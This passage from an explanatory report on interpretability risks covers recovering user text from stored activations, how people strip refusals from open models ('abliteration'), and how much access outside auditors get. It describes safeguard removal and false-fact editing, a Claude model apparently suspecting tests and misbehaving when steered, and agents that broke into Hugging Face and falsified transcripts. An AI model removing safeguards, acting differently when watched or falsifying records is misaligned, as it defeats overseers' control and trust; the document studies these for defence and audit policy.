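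The information was still detectable after 24 exchanges about public topics, when the original classifier identified the condition for 42% of people, compared with 21% in matching conversations that had never contained it. In another model, IBM's Granite, accuracy on the condition was 69% in one run and 83% in the other. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the blurred numbers reduced it to about 50%, and doubling the noise reduced it to about 40%.

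This attack is much weaker than recovering a prompt, because the attacker has to know what to look for and needs labelled examples from other people. But it can reveal things the user never stated. A classifier estimated the ages of 300 synthetic authors from their comments with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for an estimate that ignored the text.

Fu and colleagues found traces of private information in a chip's power consumption. In a controlled service on a shared GPU, they used an ordinary account to send public requests to other people's sessions and measure the whole device's power. The measurements reduced the average error in age estimates from 11.3 years to 9.6. This is a small gain for so much access, so the result is stronger evidence that the channel exists than that attackers would use it. Restricting access to the power readings would close the channel.

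The results on stored state matter more for ordinary products. Deleting a message from the visible conversation doesn't remove its contribution to a state the server keeps using. Fu and colleagues recommend giving the state the same access controls as the prompt, and clearing or recomputing the state when a session ends.

### Rounding and averaging

An attacker can recover what users typed even if the stored activations contain small errors. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that their method still works if the error is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates. In the three-token example, the closest candidates after "a" are $(1,3)$ and $(0,2)$, which are $\sqrt2$ apart, so an error of up to 0.7 doesn't change which token the method recovers.

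Rounding has to be surprisingly coarse to do better. Suppose a company rounds each of 4,096 values to the nearest multiple of $q$. The typical error in one value is $q/\sqrt{12}$, or about $0.29q$, and the length of the whole error vector is

$$\sqrt{4096}\times\frac{q}{\sqrt{12}}\approx 18q.$$

For candidates 0.62 apart, the guarantee no longer holds once $q$ reaches about 0.017. But if an attacker picks the nearer of two candidates, only the part of the error along the line between them can affect the choice. If the errors in different values are independent, that part is typically $0.29q$, so the attacker starts making frequent mistakes only when $q$ is close to 1.

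Most published tests of rounding apply it to the model's weights, as companies do to save memory. Nikolaou and colleagues and Dong and colleagues rounded weights to as few as 4 bits, and their attacks worked about as well as before. Compressing a model evidently doesn't protect its users, but these tests didn't measure the effect of rounding a saved file of activations.

Averaging protects people better if the average covers enough of them. A steering vector averaged over thousands of conversations reveals little about any one. Updating the average can undo this. If a company publishes the average activation $m_{100}$ over 100 users and later $m_{101}$ over the same users and one more, anyone can calculate the new user's vector:

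$$h_{101}=101\,m_{101}-100\,m_{100}.$$

Averaging activations over the tokens of a single text is less safe than averaging over many texts. Morris and colleagues (2023) trained a program that reconstructed texts from sentence embeddings, which represent a whole passage with one vector. The embeddings came from models designed to preserve meaning, so the result may not apply to averages of a chatbot's activations.

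### Why noise tends to protect too little or damage too much

Dong and colleagues added noise in several ways and measured how well Llama 3 8B still answered MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Setting at least 70% of the activation values to zero lowered the model's score close to the guessing level, but the reconstructed texts still scored over 70 out of 100 for similarity to the originals. Adding noise to the input vectors stopped the attack only at levels that also reduced the model to guessing.

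The similarity figure makes the attack look stronger than it was. Elsewhere in the study, reconstructions with similarities of about 67 to 77 had F1 scores of only about 30, so a similarity of 70 may mean the attacker recovered the topic but little of the wording. The attack that uses the weights was far more fragile, and in one test it recovered nothing meaningful at any noise level.

Bell tested more systematically whether noise could hide the text while keeping the model useful. The attacker saw one noisy activation vector and had to pick the matching text from 50,000 candidates. Bell counted a setting as moderately private if the best attacker succeeded at most half the time, and as moderately useful if the model's preferred next token stayed the same at least half the time. None of the 1,536 combinations of model, layer and Gaussian noise met both conditions, even when the next token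 had to stay the same only 20% of the time.

A simplified version of Bell's mathematics shows where the difficulty comes from. Let $F_i$ measure how strongly the model's predictions react to changes in direction $i$ of the residual stream, and let $s_i$ be the variance of the noise in that direction. For small noise, the damage to the predictions is about $\frac12\sum_i F_i s_i$, and the company wants to keep this below some budget $K$. Now take two activation vectors that differ only in direction $i$, by an amount $\delta$ with $F_i\delta^2=\rho^2$. How easily an attacker can tell them apart depends on the difference relative to the noise:

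$$\frac{\delta^2}{s_i}=\frac{\rho^2}{F_i s_i}.$$

The products $F_i s_i$ for all $d$ directions add up to at most $2K$, so at least one of them is no larger than $2K/d$. In that direction,

$$\frac{\delta^2}{s_i}\ge\frac{\rho^2 d}{2K}.$$

With $d=3{,}584$ and $\rho^2=K=1$, the right-hand side is 1,792, so the two vectors are about 42 standard deviations apart. The company has to spread its budget over thousands of directions, while the attacker needs only one. But real prompts may never differ in exactly that direction, and Bell acknowledges that the theorem alone doesn't explain the 1,536 failures.

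Carefully placed noise can seem to work if the test uses a weak attacker. On Mistral 7B, Bell concentrated noise in 128 directions chosen to confuse the attacker as much as possible for a given amount of damage. An attacker who simply picked the nearest candidate succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% against other noise that did similar damage. An attacker who knew which directions contained the noise and ignored them succeeded every time. A company should therefore assume that attackers know how its defence works.

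The most protective noise in the study was weaker in directions that matter for predictions and stronger elsewhere. The decoder that had recovered 94% of GPT-2 texts recovered none with this noise, but still recovered 23% with noise of the same nominal strength in all directions. However, the more protective noise was never both moderately private and, by Bell's standard, moderately useful.

Bell also built a model that keeps the information for predictions in a narrow channel and the rest in a wider memory, which leaves more room for noise. This model achieved the compromise that the ordinary models couldn't, but it predicted text much worse. On average, it gave the correct next token about a fifth to a sixth of the probability that an ordinary model of the same size did.

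The result may not cover every use of stored activations. The attacker's list of candidates always contains the true text, which helps a great deal, although an attacker who recovers one token at a time also has a complete list. Bell tested only Gaussian noise in depth. Dong and colleagues' experiments with other kinds of noise support the result, but they used only one model. More importantly, Bell judges a noisy vector's usefulness by whether the model can continue its computation from it. A researcher who trains a probe only needs to find differences between groups, and independent noise averages out over thousands of examples. Noise that makes a KV cache useless may therefore be acceptable in a probe's training set, but it would be less suitable for training a sparse autoencoder, which has to reconstruct individual vectors accurately.

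### User text in interpretability research

Training a probe to detect self-harm or medical emergencies requires examples of people writing about these subjects. If the examples come from real conversations, the training set contains some of the most sensitive text a company has, already sorted by topic. The probe itself reveals much less than the training set because it condenses all the examples into a few thousand coefficients.

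If researchers anonymise a conversation by replacing a name in the text but keep the original activations, anyone with the model's weights can recover the name by testing each token in the vocabulary against the stored vector. Deleting the vectors for the name isn't enough, because all later activations depend on the name too. The safe order is to remove the name before running the text through the model.

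Feature pages can reveal what users typed without any attack, because they show the passages that activate a feature most strongly. A narrow feature may respond to one company, illness or unusual name, so its passages could come from a handful of people. If a company built its dictionary from customers' conversations, these pages would show customers' messages to everyone with access. The company could avoid this by choosing the displayed passages from public text.

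Data-protection authorities have paid more attention to weights than to activations. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model's weights are not personal data, because training turns the original records into abstract mathematical representations. That argument doesn't apply to activations, because the model computes them from one user's prompt and they can be used to identify that prompt exactly. Nikolaou and colleagues want the same legal duties to apply to stored activations as to prompts.

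This argument is strongest for the developer, which always has the weights and so can try to recover the text from stored activations. If the developer deletes a customer's conversation but keeps the activations for every token, it still has the conversation in another format.

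## How knowledge of safety mechanisms is misused

Interpretability research can help people disable a model's safeguards. They need only a published finding and a copy of the weights, not stolen records. The best-documented case involves refusals. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with things like weapons or fraud, and in 2024 researchers found a simple structure in the models' activations that largely controls this behaviour. Within two years, people had used the finding to make thousands of model files that rarely refuse anything and had posted them on public websites.

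### From a research finding to altered models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a direction in the residual stream that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The direction could have been a by-product of something else, so they tested whether changing it affected the models' behavior. When they suppressed it, the models answered harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. This is good evidence that the direction helps cause refusals.

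Anyone who has a model's weights can use the same result to change the model permanently so that it no longer uses the direction. Hobbyists call such models "abliterated", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration", and share them on Hugging Face, the main public site for model files. The change stops the model from withholding information but adds no new knowledge.

Refusal is probably somewhat more complex than the title "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (2024) suggests. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several independent directions that can each influence refusal. This may partly explain why some altered models still refuse a fair number of requests.

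### How many altered models there are

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for text models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" or "role-play". By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. Download figures were missing for 837 of the repositories.

The 8,608 repositories are a small part of the site, which held over 2 million models at the time. One ordinary model, a 7-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, had 38.4 million downloads, almost as many as those repositories combined.

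Neither figure shows how many people use altered models. Someone who rents a new machine every day downloads the same model each time, and many repositories contain compressed copies of a model that someone else altered. The keyword search probably also counted role-play models whose makers did not alter the refusals, and it would miss altered models whose names contain none of the keywords. Readers who need exact figures may want to check the two-page notice that Sokhansanj published about the article in January 2026.

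Five accounts provided 60.6% of the downloads, and twenty provided 85.8%. Hugging Face could therefore remove much of what people currently download by acting against a few accounts, but anyone who kept the files could upload them again.

The study sorted the repositories by model family, size and file format, not by how their makers had removed the refusals. Of the 20 altered models that Sokhansanj selected for testing, 15 have names that mark them as abliterated, and the makers of at least four of those trained them further. The selection favoured large and recent models, so these proportions may not hold for the other repositories.

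NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a news report from May 2026, provides better evidence on the methods. At that time, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, which have had their refusal direction removed, up from about 600 in 2024. NPR also cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models now outnumber those altered in other ways. NPR gives no percentages.

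*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger number, using a broader definition. The researchers mapped how 17,104 models on Hugging Face descend from one another and from particular training datasets, then used the map to infer which models lack safeguards, identifying 11,598. They tested a random sample of 84 of these and found that all lacked safeguards, which suggests that less than about 4% of the total are mistakes. But the total includes models that never had safeguards. The most popular, with over 19 million downloads, is the base version of Mistral 7B, which its developer released without any. The figure of 11,598 is therefore an estimate of the supply of unguarded models, and is little help in estimating how often people remove refusals.

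Lin and colleagues also looked for products built on these models and found 52 web applications, 229 open-source programs on GitHub and 32 listings on underground forums. Many offered erotic role-play or uncensored chat, and some offered help with hacking or malicious code.

### What altered models will answer

Sokhansanj gave 50 prompts to the 20 altered models and to 5 models with their original safeguards. On average, the altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the prompts, and the unaltered models with 19.2%. For plainly harmful instructions, such as writing a phishing script, compliance rose from roughly zero to more than 75%. Larger models weren't consistently more or less compliant than smaller ones.

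One model in the unaltered group, distilled by DeepSeek, complied with 39% of the requests, which raises the group's average. The other four averaged about 14%.

The 80% figure shows that the refusals were mostly gone, but it is a poor measure of danger. Nearly half of the prompts concerned matters that Chinese rules regulate, and one asked for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. The test also didn't check whether the answers were correct. GPT-5 judged whether the models had complied, and it agreed with Sokhansanj in 99.7% of 300 samples. In the preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a less accurate model was the judge and the altered models scored 74.1%, so the choice of judge probably changes the score by a few points.

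In a pilot published in July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorist activity. Two of the models had been altered, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27, around a third of the responses gave meaningful help beyond what an ordinary search would find. Models complied 17% of the time when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research, even when the technical content of the request was the same. A determined person can evidently get considerable help from models that still have their safeguards.

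The pilot was small, covering 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, and the testers asked each question once without following up. Its director makes two broader claims that are plausible but that the pilot did not test. He considers an altered model on private hardware close to an ideal technology for terrorists, because it is cheap and easy to use and no provider can watch or stop them. He also thinks that people can probably remove the refusals from every open-weight model. The organisation has also recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, with links to over 70 deaths. That count covers AI tools in general and gives no separate figure for altered models.

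There is still little direct evidence that terrorists use altered models. NPR mentions one person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack. But people who run a model on their own computer leave no record with a provider, so the small number of known cases doesn't show that such use is rare.

### How much interpretability added

Before anyone had found a direction for refusals, people could already remove them by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. Sokhansanj cites a 2023 study in which 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card made Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe prompt it had rejected. In the same year, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent under $200 to remove most of the safeguards from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2.

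| | Fine-tuning | Removing the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost for 70 billion weights | Under $200, according to Lermen and colleagues | Under $5, according to Arditi and colleagues |
| Time | About an hour for a Llama 2 model | As little as a few minutes with recent software |
| Harmful answers to train on | A small collection | None |
| Damage to the model | Little loss on general tests | Little loss on most general tests, but changes in unrelated behaviour |

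The figures come from different models and years, so the table shows the difference only roughly. A saving of $195 would hardly matter to anyone serious about removing a model's refusals. Arditi and colleagues judged that their method made this only marginally easier and did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights.

The drop in the skill required is probably more important. NPR quotes Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, as saying that the work once needed a senior data scientist and that anyone with an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. His company sells safety testing, so he has some interest in stressing the threat, but the tenfold growth in abliterated models fits his account. Better open models and home computers that can run them could also explain the growth.

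Fine-tuning also remains useful alongside interpretability methods. The most compliant model in Sokhansanj's test was a merger of several models, one of which had itself been altered. Models made by combining direction removal with further training were nearly as compliant. The 2024 finding mainly made it easier to do something people could already do. Without it, a terrorist group with one competent programmer would have had much the same options, but a curious teenager might not have tried.

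### What else changes in an altered model

People who share abliterated models often present the change as surgical. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested this claim on a task unrelated to refusals. Four models, acting as research director at an investment fund, predicted whether shares would rise or fall in the coming week. The models were the original versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and abliterated versions of them from a single supplier. Each model received the same reports on 60 Warsaw companies over 18 weeks and answered five times per company per week, for a total of 21,600 decisions across the four models.

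The altered Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the altered Qwen 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). The market's overall rise during the 18 weeks can't explain the gap, because the models read identical evidence and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. None of the models predicted prices with any skill. Neither original model refused any task, so the gap can't be due to opinions that the originals withheld by refusing.

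On a scale from 0 to 1, the altered Qwen's self-rated confidence was 0.109 higher than the original's, while the altered Gemma's was 0.008 lower. Both altered models used fewer words of doubt when they criticised their own decisions, but this result is more tentative because Fafuła settled the list of such words only after the experiment had begun.

The study is a draft by one independent researcher and uses a single task in Polish. The supplier hasn't fully published its procedure, so something other than the missing refusal direction may have caused part of the shift. Fafuła also didn't test a fine-tuned model, so it's unclear whether fine-tuning would have done less damage.

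Fafuła had to discard a complete run because the altered Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions. People who download altered models rarely check for such faults. Criminals may not care, but security researchers and companies that find ordinary refusals a nuisance also use these models, and they may be relying on a system whose judgement has changed in ways nobody has measured.

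### Steering and knowledge editing

The same steering technique can strengthen or weaken a safeguard. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) describes one method used both to weaken a model's refusals and to reduce deception. The two uses differed only in the concept and the direction of steering. A developer who releases a tool for making models more honest can't easily assume that nobody will use it to weaken refusals. Knowing what a monitor detects can likewise help someone avoid it.

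Knowledge editing changes a particular fact that a model has learned and is meant to leave the rest intact. It would let a developer correct an outdated model without the expense of retraining it. But the technique works just as well for inserting false statements, and researchers usually test it with them. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In 2023, as a warning, the French company Mithril Security edited an open model to output that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name resembling that of the original developer. Such a change would hardly affect the results of a general test, because the model still answers almost everything else as before.

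People who distribute models with refusals removed usually label them that way, and users choose them for that reason. But someone can also pass off an edited model as the original, so users need a way to check where a file came from. If the original developer signs its files digitally, users can detect the substitution by verifying the signature.

Interpretability's contribution to knowledge editing is also debatable. Meng and colleagues located the layers that seemed to store a fact and then edited them. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the location results were of little use for predicting which layer was best to edit. Someone who wants to insert a false fact may therefore not need to find where the model stores the correct one.

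### Who is able to make these changes

All of these methods require either the model's weights or write access to its activations, meaning permission to change its internal values while it runs. An ordinary user has neither and can only try to get an answer through prompts.

With an open-weight model, everyone has the necessary access, and the developer can't take it back. If the developer releases a new version with better refusal training, people can keep using the old one. The largest models are too big for home computers, but their size doesn't protect their refusals from someone who can rent enough hardware. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) report experiments on Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot with a trillion weights. So far, most people who use altered models seem to run them themselves. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 available through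 OpenRouter, a large service that offers models from many providers.

Someone who steals a closed model gets the same power over it as someone who downloads an open one, though far fewer people steal models. The thief also escapes any filters outside the model, because those stay on the company's servers. The only safeguard left is the model's own refusals, which are easy to remove. A company assessing the damage from a possible theft should assume that the thief will have a version that doesn't refuse.

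Hosted steering services fall between these cases. Removing harmful features, as Goodfire did, would not be enough if customers could upload their own directions, since they might have found a refusal direction elsewhere. The provider would then also have to check the model's answers, and could suspend customers who abuse the service. Write access to a closed model deserves much stricter control than access to an open-weight one, which an abuser can download anyway.

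Paid fine-tuning is a similar exception, because the customer changes the weights without receiving them. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of a commercial OpenAI model through the company's fine-tuning service, using ten harmful examples and very little money. A provider can screen the training examples and test the result before letting the customer use the model, but nobody can do this for a model on someone's own computer.

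### Can training make safeguards permanent?

Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep a model safe even when someone can modify it. Typically, the developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model as an abuser would, then adjusts the original so that the same attack would be less effective. The developer has to do this without damaging useful abilities or making legitimate fine-tuning impossible, and can train only against attacks it has thought of.

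A simpler defence protects against removal of the refusal direction. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained small models to give longer refusals that explain what is wrong with a request, which seems to spread refusal over more of the models' activations. Removing the refusal direction then lowered these models' refusal rates by at most 10 percentage points, compared with 70 to 80 for ordinary models. An attacker can still switch to fine-tuning, and Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026) reported that simple attacks defeat the fine-tuning defences they studied.

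Sokhansanj found that Microsoft's Phi models made up 3.5% of altered models before March 2025 and 1.4% afterwards, and suggested that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove. Falling interest in Phi would explain the drop equally well.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model has worked better than protecting its refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts about biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such texts, over ten times more than earlier defences had withstood, and their other abilities did not suffer. An attacker who removes such a model's refusals therefore gets little knowledge of biological threats from it. But the models could still use dangerous information from the prompt or a search tool. Filtering is also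 harder for subjects like hacking, where the harmful knowledge overlaps heavily with what a good programmer needs.

Companies that keep their model's weights private can add layers of protection outside the model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that check what users ask and what the main model answers. In an automated test with 10,000 attempts to get round the safeguards, these classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. A successor from January 2026 includes probes, which let it check with much less compute, so interpretability helps the defence here. These layers would still work if an attacker got past the model's own refusals, but they offer no protection once the weights have left the company.

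A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore judge the model as it will behave once someone removes its refusals. The director of Tech Against Terrorism calls for such tests and says he knows of no major open-weight release that came with one. OpenAI had run a similar test in August 2025. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, it trained a version without the usual refusals to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered. The comparison shows how much the release added to what was available at that time. Developers would have to repeat it for every stronger model, and a bad result is useful only if the developer is willing to withhold the weights.

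## How much of a model outside auditors may see

Anyone with enough hardware can repeat OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, because the weights are public. Auditors of a closed model depend on the access its developer gives them. They can find more problems with more access, but anyone who sees a model's internals could leak them.

*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that shows what an outside auditor might miss. The model took no harmful action in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in more than 80% of them it wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers found directions in its activations that seemed to represent this suspicion and steered the model away from them. Steering away from some of these directions made it misbehave in up to 8% or 9% of cases, though the rate was 0% to 5% in most settings. Steering with random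 directions had no such effect. An auditor who could only send prompts would have seen the perfect score and perhaps the remarks about testing, but couldn't have checked whether the two were connected.

### What prompts alone can miss

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need to see inside a model because there are far too many possible inputs to test. Suppose an auditor sends $n$ random prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting it to 5% gives

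$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 prompts without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million prompts a day could still fail 30,000 times a day. Random prompts are also very unlikely to contain the trigger for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody has trained the model to show only after a particular phrase.

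An auditor with access to a model's gradients can calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely. One who can alter the model's activations can look for failures that no tested prompt has produced. Fine-tuning helps auditors distinguish a model that lacks a dangerous ability from one that has it but refuses to use it.

Black-box auditors, who see only a system's inputs and outputs, can't examine its parts separately. If the system refuses a request, they may not know whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. This matters when judging the risk from a stolen model, because the thief wouldn't get the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without correcting the fault they were meant to detect.

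Auditors can't answer every question from a model's internals. Casper and colleagues also want them to see "outside-the-box" information, such as source code, training data and the results of the company's own tests. This information can help an auditor trace a fault to the data or decision that caused it, which is hard to do from the weights alone.

Their comparison of auditing techniques suggests that auditor access conflicts with security less than it appears to. Under de facto white-box access, auditors can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its parameters. Every technique in the comparison that works with full white-box access also works under this arrangement, including gradient-based attacks, interpretability and fine-tuning. The developer would still have to limit what the analyses return, since someone who exports the inputs and outputs of enough linear maps can reconstruct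 the weights.

Both sides have a stake in how much access auditors get. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from better access. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

### The case for starting with prompts

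Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have. Black-box audits don't expose the company's algorithms or data, and they cost less than other kinds of audit. Auditors can also use the same test on different models and repeat it after each update.

Their strongest argument is that a harmful answer is better evidence than a probe score, because nobody can deny that the system produced the answer. If a probe labelled "deception" gives a high score, the company can dispute whether the probe detects deception, and it might be right, given how unreliable interpretability tools can be.

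Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, so they can calculate how much evidence an auditor needs. Suppose a rule allows at most one failure in 10,000 prompts. If the law presumes that a model breaks the rule until someone shows otherwise, about 30,000 random prompts without a failure would show compliance at 95% confidence. If the law presumes that the model complies, the auditor has to find enough failures to show that it doesn't. For a limit of one failure in a billion, showing compliance would take 3 billion prompts, so the auditor would need another kind of evidence.

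Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice, and they suggest adding other information, such as token probabilities, where necessary. But they think auditors often don't need full access to how a company builds its models, because an audit that has to work for many systems can't be tailored to each one. This argument is convincing for hiring software, their case study, because many companies sell it. It is less convincing for the most capable models, since only a few companies make them and a single rare failure could do great harm.

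### Three grades of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the level below.

| Level | What the auditor receives | Questions it can help answer | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Answers, written reasoning, checkpoints, a version without refusal training, filters that can be switched off, and basic facts about data and safeguards | Does the model have obvious dangerous abilities, and do the safeguards contain them? | Harmful answers, the reasoning text, and details of the filters |
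| AL2, grey-box | Token probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning on the auditor's own data, filter responses, and the company's test methods | How likely is a rare answer, and can a little training bring out a hidden ability? | The model's hidden width, and working ways round the safeguards |
| AL3, white-box | Activations, gradients, all logits, fine-tuning with a custom objective, the filters themselves, full internal reports, and detailed information about training data | Does the model recognise tests or hide abilities, and do the company's own results hold up? | Parameters, training methods, filter thresholds, and collections of successful attacks |

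Auditors need AL3 to use probes, sparse autoencoders and steering, because AL2 doesn't include activations. But AL2 can still save an auditor much work. Suppose a dangerous answer begins with a token whose probability is 0.001. Estimating that probability to within about 10% by sampling takes around 100,000 answers, whereas an interface that returns token probabilities gives it in one request. Token probabilities can also reveal the model's hidden width, but an attacker would find an auditor's notes on how to get around the safeguards far more useful.

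Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now without serious security risks. They recommend letting auditors work through an interface or on site, so the weights stay on the developer's servers. They also suggest temporary accounts, permissions limited to what each person needs, records of every file opened, staff screening and confidentiality agreements.

A few auditors need not add much to the chance of a leak if they work under the same controls as employees. Suppose 200 employees can reach a model's internals, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is

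$$1-0.999^{200}\approx18.1\%.$$

Six auditors with the same individual risk would raise it to 18.6%. These probabilities are invented, and auditors could be riskier than employees because they may take notes back to a small organisation with weaker security or go on to work for a rival. Charnock and colleagues warn that even an honest evaluator could unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to another.

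### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code doesn't specify exactly what "appropriate" means, but Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring at least AL1. For monitoring after release, the code calls for access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards and to the model's written reasoning. Evaluation teams must also get training data and past test results when appropriate for the particular risk and test method.

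The argument for requiring access to internals relies on a different part of the code, which is meant to ensure that evaluations don't underestimate a model's abilities. Charnock and colleagues say companies may provide activations or custom fine-tuning for this purpose, but they consider such access beyond the current state of the art. They acknowledge that others could interpret the code differently. A company that refuses to share activations could therefore probably argue that it still complies.

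The code is clearer about time, stating that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. An auditor can hardly train and check new probes in that time, even with access to every activation.

Existing audit laws mostly address problems other than how much auditors may see. Cen and Alur list New York City's rule that hiring software must have an independent bias audit every year, and the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires annual independent audits of very large online platforms. The act also limits how many years in a row the same auditor can serve. California's consumer privacy law requires risk assessments from some businesses, but doesn't require them to reveal trade secrets in those assessments. A similar exception in a law on AI audits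 could let companies withhold most of what AL3 covers.

### Assurance levels and clean teams

An audit's trustworthiness depends only partly on how much the auditor can see. A company might grant full access to one model but choose which model the auditor examines. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

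At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. This matches the best current practice. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, presumably including showing them a different model from the one it uses.

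Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive information with only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies planning a merger use a similar arrangement. A small "clean team" examines the other firm's confidential records, often in a controlled "clean room", and gives its colleagues only approved conclusions. In an AI audit, two people might read a model's activations on site and report to the others that a deception probe had flagged 3% of transcripts. The others could use the result without seeing the activations or the probe.

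A drawback of this arrangement is that the rest of the team can't check the two people's work. A probe can react to an irrelevant feature of the text, and finding such a mistake usually requires the original data. A second clean team could repeat the analysis independently, but more people would then see the internals. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having AI systems summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. This exposes less to the auditors, but they have to trust the system that writes the summaries.

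### What outsiders have received

In 2025, outside evaluators mostly worked with a model's answers. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI reported giving early checkpoints and final candidates of o3 to evaluators, including the American and British safety institutes. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic had also given these two institutes access to several versions of their safeguards, along with filter scores and details of known weaknesses. OpenAI let some outsiders fine-tune models on their own data as early as 2023. But Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model, and much of the evidence for its benefits therefore comes from open models.

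The need for deeper access became clearer in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. One of them came from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

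OpenAI gave the outside auditors about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The auditors spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could ask for more data. OpenAI also let them use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to be involved, without its cybersecurity filters. They used it to analyse the transcripts, which were too long for three people to read.

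They couldn't query the other model, which ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident and closed it to research. According to Henry, the words "activation" and "interpretability" don't appear in METR's report.

Access to the model's internals might have helped, because the agents had tried to falsify their own transcripts. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts and couldn't rule out more successful attempts. Someone with the weights could run the transcripts through the model again to recompute the activations, then apply probes for deception. But missing or falsified passages would distort the results, and METR's team might not have had time for this in six days. Since OpenAI encrypted the model and didn't report deleting it, a later investigation may still be possible.

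OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. To protect its intellectual property, it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. The researchers also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about the text. They stand by their conclusions, but an auditor with a legal right to return wouldn't face the same pressure.

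METR has since called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to its causes. According to The Decoder, these investigations would include checking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and could take weeks or months.

### Evaluators inside the companies

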